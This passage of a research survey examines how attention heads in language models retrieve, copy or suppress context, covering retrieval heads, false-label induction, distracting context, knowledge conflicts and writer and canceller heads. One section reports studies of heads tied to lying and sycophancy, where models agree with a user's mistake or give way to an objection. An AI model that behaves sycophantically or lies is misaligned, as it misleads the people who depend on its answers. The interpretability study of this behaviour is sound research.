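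When Wu and colleagues masked the 50 highest-scoring heads, every model's score on the test fell below 50 out of 100. Masking random heads lowered scores much less. With only the strongest heads masked, a model might mention the sandwich but not the park. With more masked, it made up a fluent answer, such as visiting the Golden Gate Bridge. Unmodified models sometimes made up answers too. In those cases, the retrieval heads attended mostly to the first token, a common attention sink.

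The score depends on exact copying, so it can miss heads that retrieve a paraphrase or help the model reason about a passage, as *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) points out. The score also ignores what a head writes, which Gema and colleagues measure with logit-contribution scoring.

Retrieval heads have much in common with induction heads. *HeadMem* (2026) tested them on random sequences shown twice, and in a Llama model they had an average induction score of 0.195, compared with 0.023 for the other heads. Across all 1,024 heads, the rank correlation between the retrieval and induction scores was 0.70 in Llama and 0.45 in Mistral. These heads match tokens from the question to tokens in the context and attend to what comes next, except in Qwen2.5, where they attend to the matching token itself. Either way, a head will tend to attend to any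 passage that repeats words from the question, even if the passage is wrong.

### Changes from token to token

Because the retrieval score is an average, it can't show whether the same heads do the copying throughout an answer. In *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) scored the heads separately for each generated token. Their needle was "The magic word is" followed by a random string of characters, which the model could not have seen in training. At each step, a head scored 1 and counted as active if its highest attention weight fell on a needle token identical to the one the model was about to generate. Otherwise it scored 0.

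They compared the active heads with a fixed set of the 20 heads with the highest average scores. The table gives the overlap as a Jaccard index, which is the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in at least one.

| Model | Heads in total | Active per step (average) | Active at least once | Overlap with fixed top 20 | Overlap between consecutive steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,024 | 13.0 | 238 | 0.35 | 0.28 |
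| Llama-3.2-3B | 672 | 9.7 | 149 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1,152 | 20.2 | 415 | 0.46 | 0.37 |
| Llama-2-13B | 1,600 | 6.2 | 172 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| Phi-4-mini | 768 | 6.1 | 176 | 0.18 | 0.51 |

Lin and colleagues conclude that a fixed list of heads misses much of what happens at any given step. They also argue that the active heads don't simply rotate within a larger fixed pool, because the overlap falls further as the fixed set grows, from 0.35 with the top 20 heads to 0.12 with the top 100 in Llama-3.1-8B.

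That drop is mostly due to the difference in set sizes. With 13 active heads and a fixed set of 100, the index can't exceed 13/100, or 0.13, even if every active head belongs to the fixed set. The measured value is 0.124, so nearly all the active heads must come from the top 100. Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-2-13B and Phi-4-mini are even closer to their maximums, and Qwen3-8B reaches 0.18 out of a possible 0.20. The active heads therefore do seem to rotate within a fixed pool of 6% to 15% of the heads, depending on the model. Many of the 238 heads in Llama-3.1-8B were probably active only rarely.

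The all-or-nothing score can also exaggerate how much a head changes between steps. Suppose a head puts 0.31 of its attention on the right token and 0.30 on its neighbour, and at the next step the two weights swap. The head contributes almost as much as before, but its score falls from 1 to 0. A head that puts 0.40 on the right token and 0.45 on an attention sink also scores 0. This may happen often, since many heads put a large share of their attention on sinks.

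Lin and colleagues avoided this problem in a second experiment with HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts. They measured the share of a head's attention that went to the supporting facts, leaving out sinks and nearby tokens. Heads still varied during an answer. But their illustration shows only the ten heads that varied most in one answer, so we can't tell from it how common such variation is.

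The turnover is partly predictable, however. A small network trained on the model's final hidden state predicted which heads were active at that step, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) between 0.80 and 0.86. Part of this success follows from the definition of an active head. A head can be active only if the next token is in the needle, and the final hidden state determines that token.

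Even if the set of heads doing the copying really changes, no head's function need change, since a head that copies one part of a needle may not copy the next.

### Masking the heads that are active at each step

Lin and colleagues also tested whether the model needs the particular heads active at each step. For every token, they ran the model once, noted the active heads, masked them and generated the token again. On Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy collapsed at nearly every text length and needle position. Masking the same average number of heads, chosen from the fixed list or at random, reduced accuracy much less. In a follow-up with texts of 5,000 tokens, masking 20 active heads reduced accuracy from 1.0 to zero, although several heads from the fixed top 20 became newly active. The researchers call the heads active at each step irreplaceable.

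This comparison favours the heads chosen at each step. The researchers selected them because they had just attended to the token the model was about to produce, and then tested them on that same token. A fixed list includes heads that are inactive at some steps, and masking them at those steps does little. The two conditions also masked the same number of heads only on average. The number of active heads in Llama-3.1-8B had a standard deviation of almost 8, so the step-by-step procedure masked many more than 13 heads at some steps. Because a single wrong character made the whole answer wrong, a moderate advantage on each token could also become a very large one over the full string.

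A fairer comparison would choose the heads without first observing what they do at the step being tested. Lin and colleagues come closer to this on HotpotQA, where they used a small network to predict the five most relevant heads and let the model see only the parts of the text selected by those heads' attention. Llama-3.1-8B got 45.6% of answers exactly right with the predicted heads, compared with 39.8% with five fixed heads. But on Llama-3.2-3B the fixed heads did better, by 42.8% to 38.4%, and on the other three models the predicted heads led by less than 2 percentage points. With ten or twenty heads instead of five, the lead on Llama-3.1-8B shrank to about a point or less.

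Retrieval heads look much more stable when results are averaged over many examples. In *A Broader Look into MLLM's Retrieval Heads*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) inserted a six-digit number into long videos, as either speech or on-screen text. In eight models that accept audio and video, 69% to 83% of the top retrieval heads were the same in both conditions. The rankings agreed less when the target was a natural image instead of a number, so the choice of heads seems to depend more on what the model has to find than on the form it appears in. The heads could still change from token to token, since averaging would hide this, but the overlap is evidence against the idea that a model uses a new set of heads for every kind of input.

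### Retrieving from the wrong place

Wu and colleagues noticed that, even without masking, a model sometimes answered with irrelevant material from the haystack while its retrieval heads were active but attending to the wrong passage. This is direct evidence that retrieval heads as a group take part in both successes and errors. However, the researchers do not report how many such cases they saw, and they did not intervene on the heads to see whether the answer would change.

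Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) made such interventions in *When Context Changes*. They gave models texts in which a variable, such as a user's preferred learning style, takes several values in turn, and asked for the current one. On a simple version of the task, Qwen2.5-7B made 333 errors, and in 331 of them it returned an old value of the right variable. The model still represented the current value when it made such errors. In a version written as dialogues, a probe (a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activations) gave the current value an average probability of 84.8% when the model answered with an old one. Of the attention that went to old or current values, the share on old values was 19.4 percentage points higher for wrong answers than for right ones.

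To test whether attention caused the errors, the researchers paired 120 failed prompts with versions that the model answered correctly. The correctly answered versions had the same values in the same positions, but the earlier values belonged to other variables. The researchers measured the score of the current value minus that of the old one. Patching the keys of the old values from the successful runs into the failed ones recovered 49.2% of the difference in this measure between the runs. Patching the keys of the current value made the error worse.

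They examined individual heads in Pythia-160M, which is small enough to test every head. Removing the heads that promoted old values corrected 38.4% of the old-value answers on new examples, compared with 8.7% for random heads from the same layers. The errors came mainly from the QK circuit, which matched the query with old assignments, while the OV circuit kept passing on whatever the head attended to. Replacing selected inputs to one head's keys recovered 75% of the difference in the readout, while replacing random inputs recovered 6%.

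This is good causal evidence that the heads copy accurately but from the wrong place, at least in a very small model. It is slightly weaker evidence that the same head both retrieves answers and repeats errors. Guo and colleagues chose the heads because they contributed to the errors, so removing them doesn't show that they supply the right value on other prompts. The key replacement comes closer to showing this, because it changes where a single head attends without changing the information it can copy, and it mostly corrects the answer.

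A model can make an error even when its heads attend to the right place. In *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory* (2026), models had to report whether a letter matched the one a fixed number of lines earlier. When they correctly reported a match, the five most important heads gave the target line at least as much attention as its neighbours on 88% to 91% of trials (the median across 14 models). When they missed a match, the same heads attended elsewhere on only 7% to 16% of trials, depending on how many lines back the target was.

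A classifier trained on the heads' outputs from correct trials helped locate these errors. On 41% to 57% of the missed matches, the outputs already indicated the wrong answer, although the heads had attended to the target. On another 27% to 43%, the outputs indicated the right answer, but later layers lost it. Accurate copying of bad content therefore can't explain every error involving these heads. This evidence is correlational, because a classifier can show what information an output contains but not whether the model uses it.

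### Copying false labels

Language models can learn a classification task from demonstrations in the prompt, even when the labels are wrong. If every vegetable in the demonstrations has the label "sport", the model will often give a beet that label too. *Overthinking the Truth* (Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt, 2023) studied this on 14 datasets, including sentiment, topic and hate-speech classification. With 40 demonstrations, the six-billion-parameter model GPT-J was 28 percentage points less accurate when the labels were systematically wrong than when they were right.

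The researchers read the model's prediction after each layer by applying the final unembedding matrix to the residual stream. In GPT-J, accuracy was similar with right and wrong demonstrations until about layer 13, then diverged. Disabling all attention heads after layer 16 raised accuracy with wrong labels from 37.4% to 47.6%. Disabling the feed-forward networks in those layers raised it only to 38.0%, so the harm from wrong labels in the late layers came mostly from the heads.

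To find the particular heads, Halawi and colleagues adapted the prefix-matching test for induction heads:

PM_h = Σ_same α_h(x, y_i) − [1 / (L − 1)] Σ_other α_h(x, y_i)

The term α_h(x, y_i) is the attention from the new item x to the label y_i of demonstration i. The first sum covers demonstrations of the same class as x, the second covers the others, and L is the number of labels. A head scores highly if it attends from "beet" to the labels that followed "tomato" and "garlic" but not to the one that followed "hockey".

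The five heads in GPT-J with the highest scores on a toy dataset make up about 1% of the total. Setting their outputs to zero reduced the gap in accuracy between correct and incorrect demonstrations by an average of 38.9% across the 14 datasets. Accuracy with correct demonstrations fell by only 1.3 percentage points on average, although it fell by 6 points on Ethos, a hate-speech dataset. Removing five random heads had little effect on the gap. On the toy dataset, the five top-scoring heads also raised the logit of the wrong label by 6.5 more than that of the right one, while random sets of five heads did not raise either logit more than the other.

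Halawi and colleagues called these "false induction heads", but the score does not depend on whether the labels are false. A head that attends to the labels of similar items should also score high on correct demonstrations, and if it copies those labels, it will promote the right answer. Removing it could then do little harm because other components can supply the right label from what the model learned in training. The small loss of accuracy fits equally well with heads that do almost nothing when the labels are correct. Deciding between these explanations would require measuring the signed contributions of the same five heads on matched prompts with correct labels.

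It is also unclear how far these heads overlap with ordinary induction heads. Halawi and colleagues modelled their definition on induction heads, but they did not report how the five heads perform on the repeated random sequences that Olsson and colleagues use to identify induction heads. Both kinds of head attend to what followed an earlier match and promote it. However, a false-label head has to match items of the same class, which may have no tokens in common. False-label heads are also concentrated in late layers, whereas the strongest induction heads were generally in early-middle layers in the 12 models that *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) examined.

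The same study measured how much induction heads overlap with function-vector heads. In seven models, the top 2% of heads by each score did not overlap at all, and in the other five the overlap was between 5% and 15%. Even so, function-vector heads had higher induction scores than most heads. False-label heads could likewise behave somewhat like induction heads without being among the strongest ones.

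They might also pass on a rule rather than a particular label. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studied demonstrations in which every sum was one too high, and found heads that passed on the operation of adding one. It treats swapped labels as a simpler case of the same process. Running the random-sequence test on the five heads would show whether they are also induction heads, but nothing Halawi and colleagues have published settles this.

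### Following irrelevant context

A true statement can also mislead a model, an effect called contextual entrainment. After "The capital of Japan is Tokyo. The capital of China is", the model gives "Tokyo" a higher probability than it would without the first sentence. Zheng and Shi (2026), in *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, looked for the heads responsible in Llama-3.1-8B, using 19 relations such as country to capital and object to colour. They measured the logit of the right answer minus the logit of the distracting one, and kept the 1,722 of the 2,280 test prompts on which the distracting sentence lowered this margin by at least 0.5.

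Their search gave each head an adjustable mask and optimised the masks to restore the margin. For each relation, and for a mixture of all the relations, it produced a set of 80 heads. They reported the effect of removing a set S as

R_S = [M_S(distracted) − M(distracted)] / [M(clean) − M(distracted)]

where M is the normal margin, M_S is the margin after the removal, and "clean" means the prompt without the distracting sentence. A value of 1 means that the removal restored exactly what the distraction had taken away.

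The set from the mixture scored 1.46 on average, slightly more than the 1.40 for the sets from individual relations. Of the mixture set's 80 heads, 75 also appeared in the set for at least one relation. Heads that rarely appeared in the single-relation sets had almost no effect. Zheng and Shi conclude that a shared core of heads copies distracting answers, with smaller contributions from heads that matter more for particular relations.

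A value above 1 means that removing the heads did more than cancel the distraction. Zheng and Shi also report a "clean harm" of −0.99 for the mixed set, compared with +0.52 for random heads, which suggests that the margin grew even when there was nothing to copy. They therefore tried a gentler intervention on 100 prompts, replacing the heads' outputs with those from the clean prompt instead of setting them to zero. This recovered 60.4% of the lost margin, raising the right answer's logit and lowering the distractor's. This is better evidence that the heads carry the distracting information.

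Removing these heads did little damage to the model's use of context, which suggests that they don't do most of its useful copying. On relations without a distracting sentence, the share of prompts with the right answer among the model's top three predictions rose from 82.9% to 84.1%. Spelling correction and translation from a few examples did not get worse either. On 272 harder prompts, where the model had to learn arbitrary pairings, the share with the right answer in first place stayed at 31.6%, but the share with it in the top ten fell from 66.9% to 61.0%. The heads may therefore do some useful copying that other heads can mostly take over. Zheng and Shi acknowledge that their selected prompts don't cover cases in which context helps the model answer correctly.

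*The Intrusion Pathway* (Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) studies the effect of context unrelated to the question. For example, putting "Computers are useful" before "The capital of Germany is" lowers the logit of "Berlin" by 1.1, although the added sentence doesn't mention another capital.

The researchers first tested whether certain heads copy words from such sentences. They kept a head's attention pattern fixed and replaced the value vector at one position. The output shifted from the original word towards the new one, as expected if the head applies the same rule to different content. They then removed the earlier match that an induction head would use. Copying weakened but did not stop, so the same heads can copy with or without an induction cue.

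"Berlin" lost support mainly because certain heads read less from the question, and copying from the irrelevant text mattered less. Kukreja and colleagues identified these "intrusion heads" by looking for heads that attend to the irrelevant text and whose direct contribution to the right answer falls when that text is present. Without the extra sentence, these heads attend to the question and the first token. With it, some of their attention moves to the irrelevant words, and they promote words related to the distraction.

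Across five models, the intrusion heads were largely different from the retrieval heads that use relevant context. The researchers stopped about ten intrusion heads per model, none of them retrieval heads, from attending to the irrelevant text. On average, this recovered 57% of the accuracy lost on four tasks and mostly preserved the benefit of relevant context. This is the clearest evidence that irrelevant text can do harm through heads other than those a model needs for retrieval.

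### Lying and agreeing with a user's mistake

In *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, Pandey (2026) found that one set of heads is important for both lying and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistake). For sycophancy, Pandey compared prompts in which a user states a wrong opinion with prompts in which the opinion is right. For lying, the main comparison was between true and false statements, so it didn't require the model to lie. In both cases, Pandey measured how much each head's average output differed between the two kinds of prompt.

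In twelve models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, 40% to 87% of the top heads for one comparison were also top heads for the other (median 67%). When Pandey instead told seven of the models to state something false, the overlap with the sycophancy heads was 25% to 74%.

Both of the main comparisons change whether a claim in the prompt is true, so the shared heads may be responding only to that difference. A control on Gemma-2-2B supports this. When Pandey replaced the lying comparison with another task that depended on correctness, 13 of the top 15 heads still overlapped, but only 5 did when the task did not depend on correctness. The measure is also unsigned, so it shows that a head's output changes but not whether the change favours the right or wrong answer.

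Two heads can both be important for one behavior, or one head for two behaviors, while what they write differs. Pandey found that many of the same heads were important for agreement on matters of opinion, but the direction associated with agreement was almost at right angles to the one for factual correctness. Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) studied a different situation, in which a model first answers correctly and the user then objects. In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, they likewise found little overlap between the directions for sycophancy and for truthfulness in the models they studied. The heads most associated with giving way attended heavily to the user's expression of doubt. This is consistent with the heads passing on information about the objection, but neither study measured whether the same heads retrieve correct answers from a text.

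### Which studies followed the same heads into an error

The table ranks the evidence by how directly each study compares the same heads in successful and unsuccessful cases.

| Study | Successful case | Failed or misleading case | Same heads in both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | Matched prompts with correct answers | Removal of heads and replacement of one head's key inputs | Nearly, with causal evidence from a very small model |
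| *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory* | Attention and outputs of five heads | Attention and outputs of the same five heads | Yes, by observation |
| Kukreja and colleagues | Signed contributions without irrelevant text | Signed contributions with irrelevant text | Yes, but these are mostly not retrieval heads |
| Wu and colleagues | Attention to the needle | Attention to the wrong passage | Yes, as a group, without counts or interventions |
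| Halawi and colleagues | Accuracy after removal | Outputs of five heads and the effect of removal | Suggested only |
| Zheng and Shi | Accuracy after removal | Effects of removal and patching | Suggested only, and the small loss of accuracy points partly the other way |
| Pandey | No test of retrieval | Overlap between lists of heads | Not tested |

None of these studies identifies a retrieval head on ordinary prompts and then shows, by patching, that it causes the right answer on one prompt and the wrong answer on another. That experiment would need pairs of prompts that differ only in the text the head copies, with a true answer in one passage and a false answer in the other. Research on knowledge conflicts, which produced the labels "memory head" and "context head", uses prompts much closer to this design.

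## Heads that support an answer on one input and oppose it on another

A prompt can state that the capital of Poland is London and then ask for the capital. A model that learned the right answer in training could give either city, and the sign of each head's contribution to logit(Warsaw) minus logit(London) shows which answer the head supports. Early research on such knowledge conflicts sorted heads into two types by this sign. Later experiments varied the prompt and found that some heads supported the learned answer on one prompt and the stated answer on another.

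### Memory heads and context heads

Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, paired 248 countries with one another's capitals to make almost 63,000 prompts like the one about Poland. They computed signed contributions in Pythia-1.4B on 200 of these prompts. The model gave the answer it had learned in training (the memory answer) on half of them and the answer in the prompt (the context answer) on the other half. They called a head that consistently favoured the memory answer a memory head, and one that consistently favoured the context answer an in-context head (later papers call it a context head).

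They then multiplied the value vectors of one memory head, 15.7, by −0.7. Across all the prompts, the share of context answers rose from 26% to 86.2%, and memory answers fell from 43% to 4%. Because a negative multiplier reverses the head's output instead of just removing it, this result shows that the head can control the answer, but not how much the model normally depends on it. Strengthening the same head raised memory answers only to 50%.

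Yu and colleagues noticed that the roles of heads varied between batches of five prompts, and picked out the heads whose roles were consistent. They did not claim that recalling capitals was head 15.7's only job. The main directions that the head writes correspond largely to geographical words. When the researchers applied the same multipliers to CounterFact, a collection of false statements on many subjects, the shares of both memory and context answers fell, so the original memory head served that role for only one kind of question.

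Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024) reported a stronger division in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*. They labelled the top 5% of heads in GPT-2 XL for answers from memory and the top 5% for answers from context, and suggested that the two types "may serve in a mutually exclusive capacity" when memory and context conflict. Averaged over eight models, removing the heads that worked against memory answers raised the share of those answers from 49.7% to 93.7%, and removing the heads that worked against context answers raised the share of context answers from 50.3% to 88.8%. They selected the heads using questions about capitals. Removing the same heads also worked on questions about official languages, countries and continents, though often less well.

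Another experiment by Jin and colleagues shows why the two types can't be exclusive on every prompt. When the prompt stated both the right capital and a false one, GPT-2 XL gave the right one 97.6% of the time. Its attention layers copied the right capital from the prompt, whereas with only a false statement they had extracted it from the country's name. Because part of the context was true, copying from it supported the memory answer. Jin and colleagues also acknowledge that the heads they identified may have other functions.

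Kahardipraja, Achtibat and colleagues (2025), in *The Atlas of In-Context Learning*, sorted heads in three larger models, including Llama-3.1-8B. Their score for each head was

D_h = average relevance with a false passage − average relevance with no passage

A head's relevance is an estimate of how much its output supported the model's answer. The researchers calculated it by tracing the answer back through the network. They called the 100 heads with the highest scores in-context heads and the 100 with the lowest scores parametric heads. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing 20 heads of the type a question should require reduced performance by 14% to 64%, depending on the dataset and the passage. Heads selected using NQ-Swap questions also mattered for TriviaQA questions.

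This is good evidence that some groups of heads matter more when there is a passage to read. However, the method could not have found a head that supports an answer on one input and opposes it on another. The two lists are opposite ends of one ranking, so no head can appear on both, and a head that contributes strongly with and without a passage gets a score near zero. Kahardipraja and colleagues also set negative relevance to zero because this separated the two types more clearly, but it makes a head that opposes the answer look like one that does nothing. They note that several heads do inhibit answers and that some are not specialised for either role.

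### A false sentence and a false paragraph

The most direct challenge to the two types is an experiment by Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*. They gave Gemma-2b three kinds of prompt about capitals:

- **No conflict:** "The name of the capital city of France is"
- **One false sentence:** the same words completed with "Beijing", then repeated without an ending
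- **A coherent false paragraph:** a claim that Beijing is the capital of France, a few sentences about its culture and landmarks, and then the question

They used only countries whose capital the model knew. For each of the two kinds of conflict, they set the output of one head at a time to zero and measured the average change in the probability of each answer. The table shows the four heads whose removal most raised the probability of the context answer after one false sentence. A positive number means the answer became more likely without the head, so the head had been making it less likely.

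| Answer and kind of prompt | Without head 8.0 | Without head 15.6 | Without head 9.3 | Without head 13.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context answer after one sentence | +0.18 | +0.16 | +0.13 | +0.11 |
| Context answer after the paragraph | +0.04 | +0.08 | −0.17 | −0.13 |
| Memory answer after one sentence | −0.03 | −0.04 | −0.08 | −0.03 |
| Memory answer after the paragraph | −0.03 | −0.04 | +0.09 | +0.07 |

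Heads 8.0 and 15.6 worked against the context answer in both cases. Heads 9.3 and 13.5 worked against it after one sentence but supported it after the paragraph. Li and colleagues call all four "context heads", which is confusing because, by the earlier definition, removing a context head should make the context answer less likely. By that definition, heads 9.3 and 13.5 behave as memory heads after the sentence and as context heads after the paragraph.

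Heimersheim and Nanda warn that changes in probability can mislead, but the two answers move in opposite directions in every case, so a logit difference would very probably show the same reversals. The evidence is still thin, because it covers four heads in one model on one kind of fact, with no reported margin of error. Some of the smaller numbers also look doubtful. In a related test on paragraph prompts, the memory answer's probability started at only 0.03, which leaves hardly any room for falls of 0.03 and 0.04.

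The researchers also removed whole attention modules, each containing all the heads in a layer. This raised the memory answer's probability on all three kinds of prompt in only 6 of the 26 layers. The low count probably makes role changes look more common than they are. Almost any damage lowers the memory answer's probability when there is no conflict, because the model already gives that answer, and raises it after the paragraph, because it is then close to zero.

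The cause of the reversals is also unclear. The paragraph in the example about France names Beijing three times and ends with a question, whereas the one-sentence prompt names it once and has no question. Li and colleagues did not examine what heads 9.3 and 13.5 attended to or wrote. The effect of removing a head also includes how later components respond, so the heads' direct contributions may not have reversed.

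Such differences greatly affect what models answer. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) compared 31 models on the same kinds of false sentence and paragraph. The paragraph raised the share of context answers in every model, by 1 to 57 percentage points. But in the Pythia models, stating the false sentence twice was enough to bring context answers to between 85% and 97%. Even an unrelated passage about plant cells, placed between the false sentence and the question, raised context answers in Pythia-2.8B from 29% to 93%. In one Qwen3 model, the same passage lowered them by 28 percentage points.

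Fouilhé and colleagues did not test individual heads, so these results do not show that any head switched between supporting and opposing an answer. The leading answer can change without such a switch. If one head contributes +2 to the memory answer and another contributes −1, the memory answer leads. If a different prompt makes the second contribution −3, the context answer leads, although both heads have kept their signs.

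### How one head could learn both roles

Li and colleagues call their finding the "superposition of contextual information and parametric memory", meaning that one head can contribute to both kinds of answer. This has little to do with superposition in the usual sense. They also offer a mathematical account of how training could produce such a head.

Their model has two layers with one head each and no feed-forward networks. It learns two tasks. In factual recall, a subject such as a country appears among irrelevant tokens, and the model must output the matching fact. In induction, a trigger token, q, is followed by another token, b, and the model must output b when q appears again. Prompts for both tasks end in q, so the last token does not indicate which task to perform.

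The first-layer head copies information about each token into the next position. The second-layer head can then attend to b, which followed the earlier q, or to the subject. Its attention scores are C₁ for b and C₂ for the subject. Its OV circuit copies b with strength C₃ and converts the subject into the matching fact with strength C₄. When a prompt contains both, the head adds

context answer: C₃ exp(C₁) / Z

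memory answer: C₄ exp(C₂) / Z

to the two logits, where Z = exp(C₁) + exp(C₂) + T − 2 and T is the length of the prompt. The head favours the memory answer if C₄ exp(C₂) is greater than C₃ exp(C₁), and otherwise favours the context answer.

The researchers prove that gradient descent, the standard training procedure, can produce this second head. Training starts from zero weights. The first step mainly trains the OV circuit to match tokens with their outputs, and the second trains the QK circuit to attend to the tokens that matter. The proof assumes that the first layer is already trained, that all token vectors are exactly at right angles to one another, and that each training example occurs once. It also replaces softmax attention with a simpler linear version, although the formula for conflicts uses softmax.

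A more important limitation is that the second layer has only one head, which has to perform both tasks if the model is to learn them. The proof therefore shows that one head can perform both, but it doesn't show that a model with hundreds of heads would tend to use one head for both. A larger model could also store facts in its feed-forward networks, which this one lacks.

The theory also doesn't fully explain heads 9.3 and 13.5. The weights fix the four constants, so the head in this model favours the same kind of answer, memory or context, on every prompt with one subject and one trigger pair. Li and colleagues say that in practice the constants should vary between examples. Even if they don't, repetition can change which answer the head favours. Suppose C₃ exp(C₁) is 2 and C₄ exp(C₂) is 3. If the pair "q b" appears once, the memory answer leads by 3 to 2. If it appears twice, the head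 attends to both copies of b, and the context answer leads by 4 to 3. The paper does not work through this case, but the example shows how a head with fixed weights could switch from the memory answer to the context answer when a prompt repeats a false claim.

### Topic, wording and true statements

Changing the topic of a question can also reverse a head's sign. Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, repeated and extended several earlier experiments on knowledge conflicts. Their prompts began with "Redefine:", made a false statement, such as "The official language of Australia is Indonesian", and then repeated the sentence, stopping just before the answer.

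The researchers first replaced "Redefine" with nine other openings, including "Pretend the following is true". The most influential heads in GPT-2 Small kept supporting the same answer, though the strength of their support varied somewhat. Sorting the prompts by topic also didn't change which answer these heads supported.

In Pythia-6.9B, by contrast, two heads, 18.10 and 24.5, clearly supported the false answer on some topics and the true one on others. Their contributions to the logit difference averaged 0.00 and 0.03 over all the prompts, but those of 24.5 had a standard deviation of 0.78. This evidence complements the experiment on Gemma-2b because it concerns what the heads write directly and doesn't depend on removing them. It doesn't show whether the heads run different computations for different topics or apply one computation to different content.

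Earlier work had found that certain heads favoured the true answer when the prompt stated a false one, and that strengthening their attention to the false answer made the model more accurate. Campregher and colleagues then made the statement in the prompt true. If these heads recognise falsehoods, strengthening them should not reduce accuracy when the statement is true, but accuracy fell steadily. With attention multiplied by ten, both models gave the true answer less than 70% of the time. The researchers concluded that the heads suppress copying whether the copied answer is right or wrong.

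One of the two heads they strengthened in GPT-2 Small was 10.7, the copy suppression head. It follows the same rule as before, but its effect on the true answer changes sign because the prompt now contains that answer. However, a multiplier of ten is far outside a head's normal range, and Pythia-6.9B often responded with words such as "the" or "also", so some of the lost accuracy may come from general damage to the model.

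### Writers and cancellers

If heads can change sides, it matters how far a sign measured on one set of prompts carries over to others. Wang (2026), in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, tested this on heads that respond to the task shown in a few worked examples. The experiments used Pythia models with 410 million, 1 billion and 1.4 billion parameters. A typical prompt was

3,5,A 1,2,B 4,5,A 2,3,B 6,3,

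and the model had to supply the last label. In this example, the label is A if the numbers add up to more than 7. The first family of rules, which Wang calls hierarchical, contains this rule and three other simple comparisons. The second, called modular, depends on whether the sum is divisible by 2, 3, 5 or 7. The readout was the log-probability of the correct label minus that of the other one.

Wang first drew up a shortlist of 20 to 30 heads per model and task. It combined the heads with the largest signed contributions in either direction with any others whose contributions depended significantly on the labels in the examples. The next step used pairs of prompts with the same final question but examples that followed different rules. For each head, Wang computed

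d_h = average of (R_direct − R_corrupt) / (R_clean − R_corrupt)

R_clean is the readout with the original rule, R_corrupt is the readout with the other rule, and R_direct is the readout after an intervention on the head's direct path to the answer. A value of 0.2 means this path alone produces a fifth of the change between the two prompts. Heads with a statistically significant value of at least 0.05 counted as writers, and those with −0.05 or lower counted as cancellers. Across the six combinations of model and task, there were 54 writer labels and 27 canceller labels, and some heads received a label in both tasks.

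Wang then kept the labels fixed and set each group's outputs to zero on 500 new prompts. The first three columns of numbers give the change in the readout in nats (natural-log units).

| Task and model | Writers removed | Cancellers removed | Both removed | Accuracy before and after removing cancellers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical, 410M | −0.25 | +0.29 | 0.00 | 54.6% → 61.4% |
| Hierarchical, 1B | −0.56 | +0.16 | −0.43 | 57.6% → 60.0% |
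| Hierarchical, 1.4B | −0.32 | +0.15 | −0.13 | 60.8% → 65.4% |
| Modular, 410M | −0.39 | +0.16 | −0.14 | 55.6% → 59.0% |
| Modular, 1B | −0.99 | +0.21 | −0.78 | 54.6% → 58.2% |
| Modular, 1.4B | −0.49 | +0.13 | −0.38 | 56.2% → 59.8% |

In every case, removing writers lowered support for the correct label and removing cancellers raised it. This is better evidence that these heads have stable roles than a list of heads that looked important on the prompts used to choose them.

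All three models are small, though, and their accuracy is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Some prompts also don't determine a correct answer. The four examples in the prompt above, for instance, also fit another rule in the same family, under which the label is A if the second number is greater than 3. That rule gives B for "6,3", so a head that pushed towards B would be counted as opposing the correct answer, although B is just as consistent with the examples.

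Removing cancellers could also have improved accuracy partly by shifting answers towards the more frequent label, whatever the rule. If all the rules and pairs of numbers are equally common, always giving that label would be right about 61% of the time on the hierarchical task and 71% on the modular one, and the models scored below those figures. The paired prompts used to assign roles give some protection against this effect, because a constant preference for one label largely cancels out between the two prompts.

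The roles carried over well between the two families of rules. When Wang applied the groups from each family to the other, removing writers still lowered the readout and removing cancellers still raised it in all three models. This is partly because the groups overlap. In each model, three heads were cancellers for both families, and no head was a writer for one and a canceller for the other.

Wang got different results when testing the groups from Pythia-410M on words. With four examples of countries and their capitals, removing either group of cancellers still raised the right answer's logit, by 0.14 and 0.23 nats. On antonyms, however, removing the hierarchical task's six cancellers lowered the right answer's logit by 1.56 nats, more than five times the size of the group's effect on its own task and in the opposite direction.

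Wang also removed one of the six heads, 11.4, on its own. This head had the most negative signed contribution of all the cancellers on both rule tasks, but removing it lowered the correct antonym's logit by 0.069 nats, so it slightly supported the answer. Its effect on capitals was close to zero.

The three cancellers from the modular task, 11.4, 12.0 and 14.3, are also among the six from the hierarchical task. Removing those three together changed the correct antonym's logit by only +0.03 nats, which is indistinguishable from zero. The loss of 1.56 nats therefore depends on the other three heads, 10.8, 13.1 and 19.15, alone or in combination with the first three.

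The antonym task was also measured differently from the rule task. Wang compared the correct label with the wrong one for the rules, but measured only the correct answer's logit for the antonyms. If removing the six heads lowered the logits of wrong antonyms by as much, the heads would not be helping the model choose. Comparing each correct antonym with a matched wrong word would settle this.

One experiment suggests why head 11.4 might oppose some answers and support others. On the rule tasks, almost all of its negative contribution came from the labels in the examples. Wang kept the head's attention weights fixed and shuffled the value vectors among positions, which removed 82% of the negative contribution on the hierarchical task and 52% on the modular one. The sign of the head's contribution thus depends heavily on the content at the positions it attends to. The head may copy labels from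 examples that look similar to the question, which would be unhelpful under a rule about sums but could be harmless or useful elsewhere. Nobody has tested this explanation on antonyms.

### When a role carries over

Evidence for fixed types and evidence for reversals come mostly from different comparisons. Heads tend to keep their signs when researchers change a prompt's opening words, move to another set of questions with passages, or swap one rule about numbers for another. Some heads reverse when the prompt changes from a false sentence to a false paragraph, when it states a true answer instead of a false one, or when the task changes from labelling numbers to finding antonyms.

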